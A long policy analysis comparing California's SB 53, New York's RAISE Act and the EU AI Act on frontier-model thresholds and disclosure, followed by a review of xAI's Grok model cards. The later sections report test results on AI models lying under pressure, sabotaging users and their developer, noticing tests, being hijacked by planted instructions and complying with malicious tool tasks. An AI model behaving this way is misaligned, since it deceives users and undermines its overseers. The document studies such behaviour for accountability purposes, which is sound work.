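Published figures do not show whether any company had passed 10^26 training operations when SB 53 became law. Claims that none had and claims that a few had may both be based on outside estimates, and they may differ in what they cover. Some may cover only the main training run of released models, while others include reinforcement learning or models still in training.

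SB 53 covers a company that has begun a training run it intends to take past the compute threshold, so the law could bind several companies before any of them had released a frontier model. The best public evidence that a company is covered is often its own conduct. A company that publishes a framework and states that SB 53 requires it accepts that it is a large frontier developer, even if it doesn't disclose how much compute it uses.

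A threshold this high mostly selects companies that can afford enormous training runs, and several of those already had system cards and safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of the law puts into statute what major companies already claim to do. Anthropic, which published more than most before the law, supported the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers were already publishing frameworks, but said that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. SB 53 can change a lot only at companies that are both very large and secretive, which describes xAI and, to a lesser extent, Meta much better than DeepSeek.

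### Fine-tuning and hosting Chinese models

American and European companies can build products on Chinese open-weight models without training their own. Suppose a French software company downloads V4-Pro, fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of legal documents and sells the result. Under the EU guidelines, the company becomes a model provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For V4-Pro, that threshold is about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on 11 trillion tokens. The French company used about one eleven-thousandth of that, so it has no obligations as a model provider, although the Act's separate rules for AI systems may still apply to its product.

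The one-third rule is a more precise proxy for whether the modification significantly changes how general, capable or risky the model is. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, companies that don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

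The lower figure is about one-hundredth of the limit for V4-Pro. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, it corresponds to training on about 113 billion tokens, which a well-funded company could plausibly use to adapt a model to a new language. A developer that hides its compute can therefore make customers who adapt its model responsible for documentation at a much lower level of compute.

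A modifier that crosses the limit becomes a new provider, but the European Commission asks it to document only its changes and the data it added. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider may also have to comply. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

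Companies that only host a model usually have even fewer duties. A European cloud service that offers V4-Pro under DeepSeek's name did not develop it, so DeepSeek remains the provider. DeepSeek also remains the provider when another company builds the model into a product. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer keeps the duties for the model unless it explicitly excludes the EU market. If the developer excludes the EU and a European company still uses the model in a product there, the duties presumably pass to that company. A developer in China could therefore shift the work to its European users by adding a sentence to its licence, but it would give up lawful access to a large market.

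SB 53 has no one-third rule. V4-Pro and any ordinary fine-tune of it use far too little training compute to be frontier models, so neither the American company that adapts it nor the one that hosts it has to produce a report. The answer is less clear for a future Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute counts the original training run towards the model's compute, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used". Under that definition, a company that adds a little fine-tuning would probably not become a frontier developer, though a court could read the two provisions differently.

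Read literally, SB 53 could make a cloud company that trains its own frontier models publish a report on a competitor's model that it hosts. The law requires a frontier developer to report when it deploys "a new frontier model", without saying that the model must be its own. The legislature probably didn't intend this, because a large developer's report has to describe risk assessments carried out under the developer's own framework.

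DeepSeek is therefore the only company likely to have to provide any documentation for V4-Pro. If the model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations and its licence qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, DeepSeek only has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. In that case, nobody has to write or publish a report on whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

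### Whether compute is a good test

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before training a model. The European Commission points out that compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. A test based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to the laws' purpose, but a company would have to build the model and run expensive evaluations to learn whether the law required it to evaluate the model. Developers could also influence the result by testing badly. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach.

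A high threshold also spares small companies. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass further legislation. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets companies know in advance whether they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify while the largest developers keep their compute figures secret.

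Efficient models are a serious problem for this approach because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. For example, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows that before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash, listed with 8 or 16 billion active parameters, performed about as well as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training data. Training a model with 16 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, the same number used for V4-Pro, would take about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

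These are DeepSeek's internal tests, and they measure general knowledge, reasoning and coding rather than the ability to cause severe harm. But results from the finished V4 models support the same conclusion. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks. V4-Flash's main training run used about a quarter of the EU's compute threshold.

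Some of that performance comes from letting the model work longer on each question, which uses computation that neither threshold counts because it happens after training. The same trained model can be considerably more capable when its users run it with more computation.

However, V4-Flash scores lower than larger models on knowledge because it has fewer parameters, and it trails V4-Pro on harder tasks that require acting over many steps. Both abilities could matter for severe misuse, because making a pathogen requires obscure facts as well as good reasoning, and a complicated cyberattack takes many steps. Training compute may therefore track some dangerous capabilities better than reasoning scores suggest.

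Leading companies can also use efficient methods, and can use the compute they save to make their models more capable. The most advanced models could then stay above the thresholds even as models below the thresholds become more dangerous. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to identify the few developers at the frontier, though falling below a threshold is poor evidence that a developer's models are safe.

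The EU is better prepared than California for efficient models that fall below the legal thresholds. The Commission can designate such a model without changing the Act, and it must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, so an efficient model stays outside SB 53 until the legislature amends the law. The EU's advantage depends on the Commission using its power. The Commission would first need some evidence about a model's capabilities, which would have to come from elsewhere if the developer publishes no safety tests.

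### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes it as the second state law specifically on frontier AI, with frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting much like California's. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the two states initially disagreed about definitions, duties and penalties. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York into line with California, so earlier descriptions of RAISE can be misleading about whom it covers. RAISE will probably add few developers, if any, to those SB 53 already covers, but it lets a second state act against them.

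*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as part of an emerging consensus that companies should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Whether any of these reaches new companies depends mainly on its definitions. A state that copies California's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations would add another enforcer but cover hardly any more developers. A model the size of V4-Pro would need about ten times as much training compute to reach that threshold.

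## What must be published and what goes only to regulators or customers

California's law mainly requires developers to publish information, while the EU's mainly requires them to prepare documents that regulators can read but the public can't. A developer subject to both laws may therefore write a good deal about safety that the public never sees. The table lists the main documents and who receives them. "Customer" means a company that builds its own product on the model, which the AI Act calls a downstream provider.

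| Source of the duty | Document | Main contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, every frontier developer | Basic transparency report | Seven facts about the developer and the model | Public |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Further items in the transparency report | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played and other steps under the framework | Public |
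| SB 53, large frontier developers | Frontier AI framework | How the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Public |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Summaries of internal-use risk | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Regulator |
| SB 53, every frontier developer | Critical safety incident reports | What happened, and when | Regulator |
| AI Act | Technical documentation | Design, training, testing and evaluation results | Regulator, on request |
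| AI Act | Information for companies that build on the model | Capabilities, limitations and technical requirements | Customer |
| AI Act | Summary of training content | Main sources of the training data | Public |
| AI Act | Copyright policy | How the company complies with EU copyright law | None specified; the Code encourages a public summary |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Serious incident reports | What happened, and how the company responded | Regulator |
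| Code, systemic-risk models | Safety and Security Framework | How the company assesses and limits systemic risk | Regulator; public summary under a condition |
| Code, systemic-risk models | Model Report | Test results, safeguards and reasons for release | Regulator; public summary under a condition |

### California's public reports

As enacted, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires every frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish seven facts: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An ordinary product page could contain all seven. Frontier developers too small to count as large do not have to publish anything about safety tests.

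A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model

The statute sets no minimum length for these summaries and doesn't require scores. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition appears to exclude cyberattacks that a human hacker directs closely with the model as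 an assistant, and harm from information that is already available elsewhere in much the same form.

The framework must address ten topics, including how the company sets and tests its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from its own use of its models. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the company chooses its own thresholds, and the law requires it only to describe its approach to them. If the framework describes a threshold vaguely, readers learn little from a statement that a model stayed below it.

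A developer can satisfy the duty by including all the required items in a system card or model card, which spares companies such as Anthropic from writing a separate report. The clause also makes the law's effect harder to see, because a card that a company once published by choice may look the same now that the law requires most of it.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This partly answers NTIA's complaint that readers can't tell whether a developer withheld something or never knew it. It doesn't help much with summaries, because a company that leaves its scores out of a summary hasn't redacted anything and so has no redaction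 to explain.

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover the internal-use assessments.

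### What the AI Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation unless the open-source exemption applies. According to the European Commission's text of Article 53, the documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and include the evaluation results. The provider must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the part of the Code covering these documents, the AI Office must state a legal basis and purpose for each request and can ask only for items it strictly needs.

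The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories of the Code of Practice's transparency chapter can use, lists who can receive each item. The AI Office can obtain training compute to two significant figures, national authorities can obtain only the order of magnitude, and customers don't receive the figure. A company that completes the form therefore has a record of the number that outsiders try to estimate from parameter and token counts. The form also covers energy use, training time and how the company selected its data. It has no field for safety test results, which the Code covers in a separate chapter on systemic-risk models.

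Customers receive the practical information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers the model's intended tasks, its licence and acceptable-use policy, the formats it accepts and produces, its architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. The Code's form lets a developer give customers the number of parameters as a range, the highest being anything above a trillion. Signatories must also answer a customer's further questions, normally within 14 days, if the customer needs the answers to build on the model or to comply with the Act. For example, a bank adding a chatbot to its website could ask how often the model makes mistakes, but would find it hard to justify a request for the results of a virology test. The bank would have to respect the confidentiality of whatever it received.

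Article 53 requires developers to have a copyright policy but not to publish it. The copyright chapter of the European Commission's Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, earlier drafts would have required companies to be open about the policy and about how they respect requests not to use copyrighted work. The third draft dropped both commitments, and the final version didn't restore them.

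#### The summary of training content

The summary of training content is the only substantive document that the Act itself requires every provider to publish. Providers must post the summary on their website, and wherever else they distribute the model to the public, by the time the model reaches the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

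The provider must name the large public datasets it used and describe the material it collected from the web. It must also list the domains it used most: the top 10% by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. It must disclose whether it trained on data from its own users, and which other companies' models it used to generate artificial training data, if those models are on the EU market. It doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and it can describe most private datasets in general terms. It reports the overall amount of each type of data by choosing one of three very broad ranges.

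The summary mainly serves copyright holders and people whose personal data a company may have used. The Commission also hopes researchers will use it to study a model's limitations and the risks in its data. The summary could, for instance, show that a developer relied on a dataset that has contained illegal images, but it would give only very indirect evidence of whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

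*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the duty, so the count is better evidence of how companies behaved during the grace period than of how they behave under threat of a fine.

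### The Code's safety documents

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires companies that have signed it and have a systemic-risk model to write two further documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which defines levels of risk and the safeguards that each level would require. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Unlike SB 53, the chapter also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

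The second document is the Model Report, which the company normally gives to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the EU market. It includes:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion
- every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs
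- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from independent evaluators
- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

The company updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office receives the report and its updates unredacted unless national security law forbids it.

Companies publish a summary of either document only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report has to include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards.

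The chapter doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company presumably judges first. The wording can support publishing nothing, on the grounds that the company's own tests and the AI Office's review are enough to assess the risk. It can also support the opposite conclusion, because the chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the goal of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and outside readers sometimes find mistakes in risk assessments. Someone who takes that recital seriously would probably conclude that a company with a leading model should nearly always publish.

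The Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be the reference if it meets certain conditions. One is that the company knows the model well enough, which the chapter treats as met for a company's own models. A developer that published no safety tests for a model in early 2025 might therefore use that model as the reference and publish nothing about a similar successor. It would have to justify the comparison in its Model Report, which only the AI Office is sure to see.

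### A developer that does the minimum

A hypothetical company has never published a safety document. It had $2 billion in revenue last year and is about to release a closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, in California and the EU. It intends to do only what each law requires.

To comply with California's law, the company first needs a framework. It could adapt the sample by METR (2025), which has placeholder sections to fill in and is free for anyone to copy. Its transparency report could then state the seven basic facts and add four sentences saying that the company tested the model for autonomous cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons; that the model stayed below every threshold in the framework; that an outside firm reviewed the biology tests; and that a committee checked the safeguards and approved the release.

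A court might expect more than that from a "summary", but nothing in the statute clearly requires more. An outside reader would learn which dangers the company considered, what it concluded and whether anyone independent took part, but not what the tests were, how the model scored, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities or how close it came to a threshold.

Readers would still learn more about dangerous capabilities from these four sentences than they did from xAI about Grok 3 or from Meta about Llama 4. The company would also face legal risk if the sentences were untrue, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

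In the EU, the minimum a company must disclose depends on whether it signs the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks and show the Commission that its way of complying is adequate, but the public would see only the summary of training content. A newspaper could use that summary to check whether its website was among the most heavily used domains, but the summary would contain almost nothing about biological weapons risks.

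A company that signs every chapter of the Code gives the AI Office a full Model Report. It also has to publish contact details for requesting documentation and, in most cases, its criteria for choosing independent evaluators. If it decides that a public safety summary isn't necessary, the public learns no more about the model's risks than if the company had not signed.

Anyone can read the California report online, so even readers in the EU would get nearly all of the developer's published safety information because of SB 53. A smaller model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not California's threshold. If the company had trained nothing larger, SB 53 would require no report or framework, and the training summary could be the only document made public. If the model were the original size but the company's revenue were $300 million, California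 would require it to publish only the seven facts.

### Compared with a voluntary system card

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has about forty pages on the severe risks that the hypothetical company covered in four sentences. With that detail, a biologist, for example, can look at the tests behind Anthropic's conclusion about biological weapons and decide whether they support it. A minimal California report would probably have to include the conclusion, because it is the result of a catastrophic-risk assessment, but it could leave out the individual tests.

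A minimal report could also omit smaller warning signs, such as Opus 5's occasional attempts to get around safety filters. SB 53 doesn't cover some other subjects. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 discussed disinformation, which the law doesn't count as a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 improves on voluntary practice in one respect, the timing of publication. A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model, so a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would break the law.

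The EU's Model Report is in some ways more demanding than a system card. A signatory has to give the AI Office random examples, while a company writing a voluntary card can choose its most flattering ones. The signatory also has to explain what would make its safety case fail and what it plans to do with the model next. The Code allows a company to file the report by sending the AI Office a public link, so a developer could publish the report with any secrets removed and then file the full version separately.

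### Whether filing with a regulator is enough

Supporters of confidential filing can argue that a regulator gets better information than the public would. A public report can't safely explain how testers defeated a model's filters or reproduce the questions in a test on dangerous pathogens. A company may also be more candid when competitors and potential plaintiffs can't read its filing. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions and, since August 2026, enforce the rules, whereas a member of the public can do little except complain. The Code protects trade secrets for similar reasons, and in its notice on training data the Commission treats a company's confidentiality as something to weigh against the public's interest.

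This is a good reason to give regulators more information than the public, but a much weaker reason to publish nothing. A company can report that its model reached a particular risk level without explaining how to make a weapon or revealing how it trained the model. SB 53 already allows companies to redact the sensitive parts.

Filing also works only if someone reads the documents closely. In a statement accompanying the safety chapter in July 2025, the independent experts who led its drafting praised the AI Office's staff but warned that it had too few. They recommended increasing its AI safety unit to 100 people and the full team implementing the Act to 200. They also observed that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, because everyone was busy with urgent deadlines. The AI Office may have grown since then, but outsiders can't judge how carefully it reads unpublished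 reports.

The Act requires providers to put training summaries online, so Blankvoort and colleagues could discover that major providers had published none. Nobody outside the AI Office could make the same check for Model Reports. If a company filed a poor one, or filed it late, researchers and journalists would have no document to criticise and might not know anything was wrong.

Outsiders also can't confirm a published test score without access to the model, so the Code's rule on access may be more useful to the public than its rule on summaries. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing unwelcome findings, provided the evaluators follow the Code's conditions, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business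 days. However, the access rule has the same exemption as the summaries rule, so a company can refuse access if its model counts as similarly safe or safer.

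## What changed at xAI and Meta

By mid-2025, xAI had published nothing about the safety of Grok 3, and Meta had mentioned tests of Llama 4 without giving results. Both have since published safety documents for newer models. xAI offers better evidence of the laws' effect, because it had published nothing for Grok 3 and later cited California's law in one document and the EU's Code of Practice in another. The company has done business as SpaceXAI since July 2026, after SpaceX bought it.

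### When xAI's cards appeared

xAI has issued a series of cards since August 2025, but people could often use a model before they could read about its safety. The table counts a public beta as availability.

| Model | First public availability | Date on the card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Already available, according to the card | 26 August 2025 | Unclear |
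| Grok 4.1 | Already available, according to the card | 17 November 2025 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

The launch dates come from Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025), Axios' *Scoop* (2026) for Grok 4.5, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The date of the Grok 4.20 beta is the least certain because it comes from an unsigned article, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*.

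The delays for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 matter more than the one for Grok 4, because SB 53 was in force by then and requires a report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model. xAI would have a defence if it used 10^26 or fewer operations to train the models, because they wouldn't count as frontier models, or if it posted the required information somewhere else on time. It could also argue that a beta is a way of evaluating a model, which the law doesn't count as deployment, but this defence is weaker because the product was open to the public.

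In July, Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, on the trade site Forkast, that the model had no card. A month later, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported the same of Grok 4.6, although that model's card is dated the day of release. Either Forkast missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests.

The series may also be incomplete, because it is unclear whether xAI published its own safety card for Grok 4.3. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* describes the model as xAI's latest flagship and gives a release date of 27 May 2026.

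### Grok 4 and the first safety policy

A week after Grok 4 came out, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that other leading laboratories treated such reports as standard. In August xAI published a model card and a finished Risk Management Framework, which replaced its earlier draft. By then it had also signed the EU Code's safety chapter, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

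xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is only about seven pages long, but it contains a result that the public would have wanted in July. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in practical laboratory work with viruses, human experts score 22%. Grok 4 scored 60% through the interface for software developers and 71% in the consumer version. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and said it had put filters on all its products to block help with biological weapons. It didn't say when it had switched the filters on, so readers can't tell whether users had unfiltered access to the model during the first six weeks.

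The card is weaker on outside testing. xAI reported that a third party had found Grok 4 less able than a human professional to carry out a complete cyberattack, but it didn't name the tester or publish the results. xAI ran no tests on radiological or nuclear weapons because it thought secrecy and controls on materials already made those risks low.

The card also introduced an honesty test called MASK, which became important to xAI's policy. Testers record the model's answer in a situation where a lie would be useful, then ask it separately what it believes. Grok 4's first answer contradicted its stated belief in 43% of cases.

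Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that a new coding model lied in 71.9% of MASK cases. In the week that California's governor signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release had breached the company's own rules. xAI's later framework requires the rate of lying on MASK to be below 50%, and the August policy presumably set the same limit.

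xAI had already offered a defence in the card: it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the score was no serious concern. This is only partly convincing, because the same card notes that the model can work as a general-purpose chat model. Honesty matters in coding too, since a programmer needs to know whether the model really ran the tests it claims to have run.

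Outsiders could see the problem because xAI had published a numerical limit and then a score above it. A vaguer policy would have protected the company better. In 2025 the only consequence was bad publicity. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks and lets the Attorney General seek a penalty if they don't.

xAI kept publishing. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, again rated the overall risk as low. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November and corrected an earlier mistake. The company had described its test of harmful requests as covering six languages, but it had actually scored only the English ones. Once it included the others, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the requests it should have refused, compared with a reported 0% for Grok 4. The two figures aren't comparable, so nobody can tell from them whether the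 model got worse.

Grok 4.1's filter also missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them directly and 20% when users tried to trick it. In its reasoning mode, the model gave dishonest answers in 49% of the MASK cases. That was just inside the limit and slightly higher than Grok 4's rate, even though xAI wrote in the same model card that training had lowered the rate.

### A framework written for SB 53

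On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI updated its policy. It renamed the document a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is close to the statute's term, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. xAI (2025) stated that the framework complies with SB 53.

The framework sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
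- It must lie in fewer than 1 in 2 of the MASK cases.

For biological and chemical weapons, the framework lists steps at which Grok should refuse detailed help, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies. xAI identified these steps with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. xAI had no such list for cyberattacks and relied on training the model to refuse, because outside tests still found Grok less capable than a human professional.

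Much of this probably predates the law. In the Grok 4 card, xAI had already referred to critical steps in its August policy, and the reported breach implies that the honesty limit also existed. SB 53 therefore seems to have prompted xAI to revise its framework and formally claim compliance, rather than to write its first real framework.

The limits are lenient. A model that lies 49% of the time under pressure passes, and so does one that answers 4% of restricted questions, which could be enough for a patient user who keeps trying. xAI also argues that putting Grok on the social network X makes the model's behaviour transparent, because the public can watch it and comment. This is a fair way to notice flattery or falsehoods, but a poor way to learn whether the model can troubleshoot virology experiments, since anyone asking for that kind of help would do so in private.

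### Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was the first that xAI is known to have issued under SB 53, and its opening pages contain a new set of facts: the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, restrictions on use, a website and a contact address. These are six of the seven items that the law requires from every frontier developer, and the Grok 4.1 card had no such section. The missing item is the release date, which would have made the seven-week delay obvious.

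The card also covers loss of control in more detail than any other xAI card. xAI used an automated tool to put Grok 4.20 in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The model acted against its user in 14% of the sabotage scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. In 9% of the audits, it mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI conceded that a model could detect a test without mentioning it. Outside evaluators examined an early version for deception and scheming and tested its refusals, but the card doesn't name the evaluators or report their findings.

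Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4 on two safety tests. AgentHarm measures whether a model will carry out openly malicious tasks using software tools. Grok 4.20 did so in 30% of cases, up from 14% for Grok 4. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack a model with planted instructions, for example in an email it reads. The rate was 33% for Grok 4.20, up from 2% for Grok 4 and 5% for Grok 4.1. The card compares Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 on most other tests but not on these two, so readers have to check the earlier cards to see the decline. xAI still concluded that, with its safeguards, Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than previous models.

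xAI seems to have copied at least one conclusion from the previous card without checking it. It wrote that Grok 4.20 does worse than humans on questions about planning genetic cloning. That was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46% against a human score of 60%, but Grok 4.20 scored 67% in the new card's own table.

The card also does not give the share of restricted biology and chemistry questions that the model answers, although xAI's framework makes that figure a condition of release. It reports only that the filter refuses almost all direct requests. The Grok 4.1 card, which California law did not require, had included the filter's error rates.

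### Two editions of the Grok 4.5 card

In July 2026 xAI changed the format. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says its main purpose is to show where the model is most useful, and more than half of it covers coding, office work and other commercial tasks. The safety part gives many results but mentions no framework, law or outside safety testing. It also leaves out the languages and contact address that xAI included in April.

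Six days later xAI issued a revised edition, also titled *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI, 2026), without listing the changes. A comparison of the two editions shows that some of the changes affect the safety results.

| Result | 14 July edition | 20 July edition |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 on CyberGym | 80.4%, first of three models | 80.4%, third of six |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on CyberGym | 0.0% | 78.1% |
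| Grok 4.5 on hazardous biology questions | 90.9%, with safeguards on | 90.9%, with safeguards off |
| Grok 4.5 on DeepSearchQA, a web-research test | 85.3% | 38.4% |

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. xAI ran Grok without its safeguards to measure pure ability, but gave Opus a score of zero because Anthropic's safeguards had made it refuse. A footnote explained the zero, but the chart still made Grok look far more capable than Opus, which is nearly its equal. In the revised edition, xAI corrected the comparison with scores from competitors' own system cards, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, using results without safeguards where it could find them.

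The change to the biology result is more worrying. Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, so a test run with them on may understate the danger. The score stayed the same while the description of the test reversed, which suggests that one of the descriptions was wrong.

The new DeepSearchQA figure of 38.4% looks like a copying error, because it is also Grok's score on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases. xAI went back to 85.3% in its next card. A web-research score has little to do with safety, but xAI could make the same mistake when reporting a virology test.

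The revision added several benchmarks in coding, circuit design and computer-aided design, and no new safety tests.

### The June framework and Grok 4.6

Shortly before the Grok 4.5 launch, xAI had also rewritten its framework. The version dated 30 June 2026 closely follows the safety chapter of the EU Code and cites it in footnotes (xAI, 2026). In it, xAI describes how it identifies and analyses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable, and promises a full assessment at least once a year. It added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the Code, to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI's security goal now includes protection against state-sponsored attackers, whereas in December the company claimed protection only against thieves without state backing.

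The new version doesn't mention California's law and has dropped both numerical limits. xAI refers to "risk tiers" without defining the boundaries between them. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller document, since the Code doesn't require signatories to publish the whole framework. SB 53 requires a published justification for any material change to a framework, and removing its only numbers surely counts as one. In the introduction, xAI says only that it may change its approach as it gains experience, though it may have published a fuller justification elsewhere.

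The June framework gives no numbers for its safety thresholds, which makes the next model card hard to check. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry is below those thresholds. With the December version, outsiders could at least see that a score of 49% had passed and one of 71.9% would not.

Otherwise the Grok 4.6 card improves on its predecessor. xAI gives Grok 4.5's score beside most of the new safety results, including those that got worse. For example, Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of requests in one set of attempts to defeat its safeguards, up from 1.5%, and responded poorly to 0.84% of messages about self-harm, up from 0.50%. Outside evaluators, whom xAI again did not name, tested the model's hacking ability with the safeguards removed and, according to xAI, confirmed the company's own results. xAI revised the card on 17 August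 and listed the changes. It had corrected the results of four tests, including those for honesty and self-harm, but did not give the original figures.

### What xAI tested

The table compares the cards. Higher scores in the first four rows mean a more capable and potentially more dangerous model, while higher scores in the next three mean a less safe one.

| | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
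|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60% | 28.7% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Hazardous biology questions | 87% | 72% | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| CyBench hacking challenges | 43% | 22.5% | 39% | 53% | Not given | Not given |
| CyberGym | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| AgentHarm, malicious tasks | 14% | 17% | 14% | 30% | Not given | Not given |
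| AgentDojo, hijacking | 2% | 26.9% | 5% | 33% | Not given | Not given |
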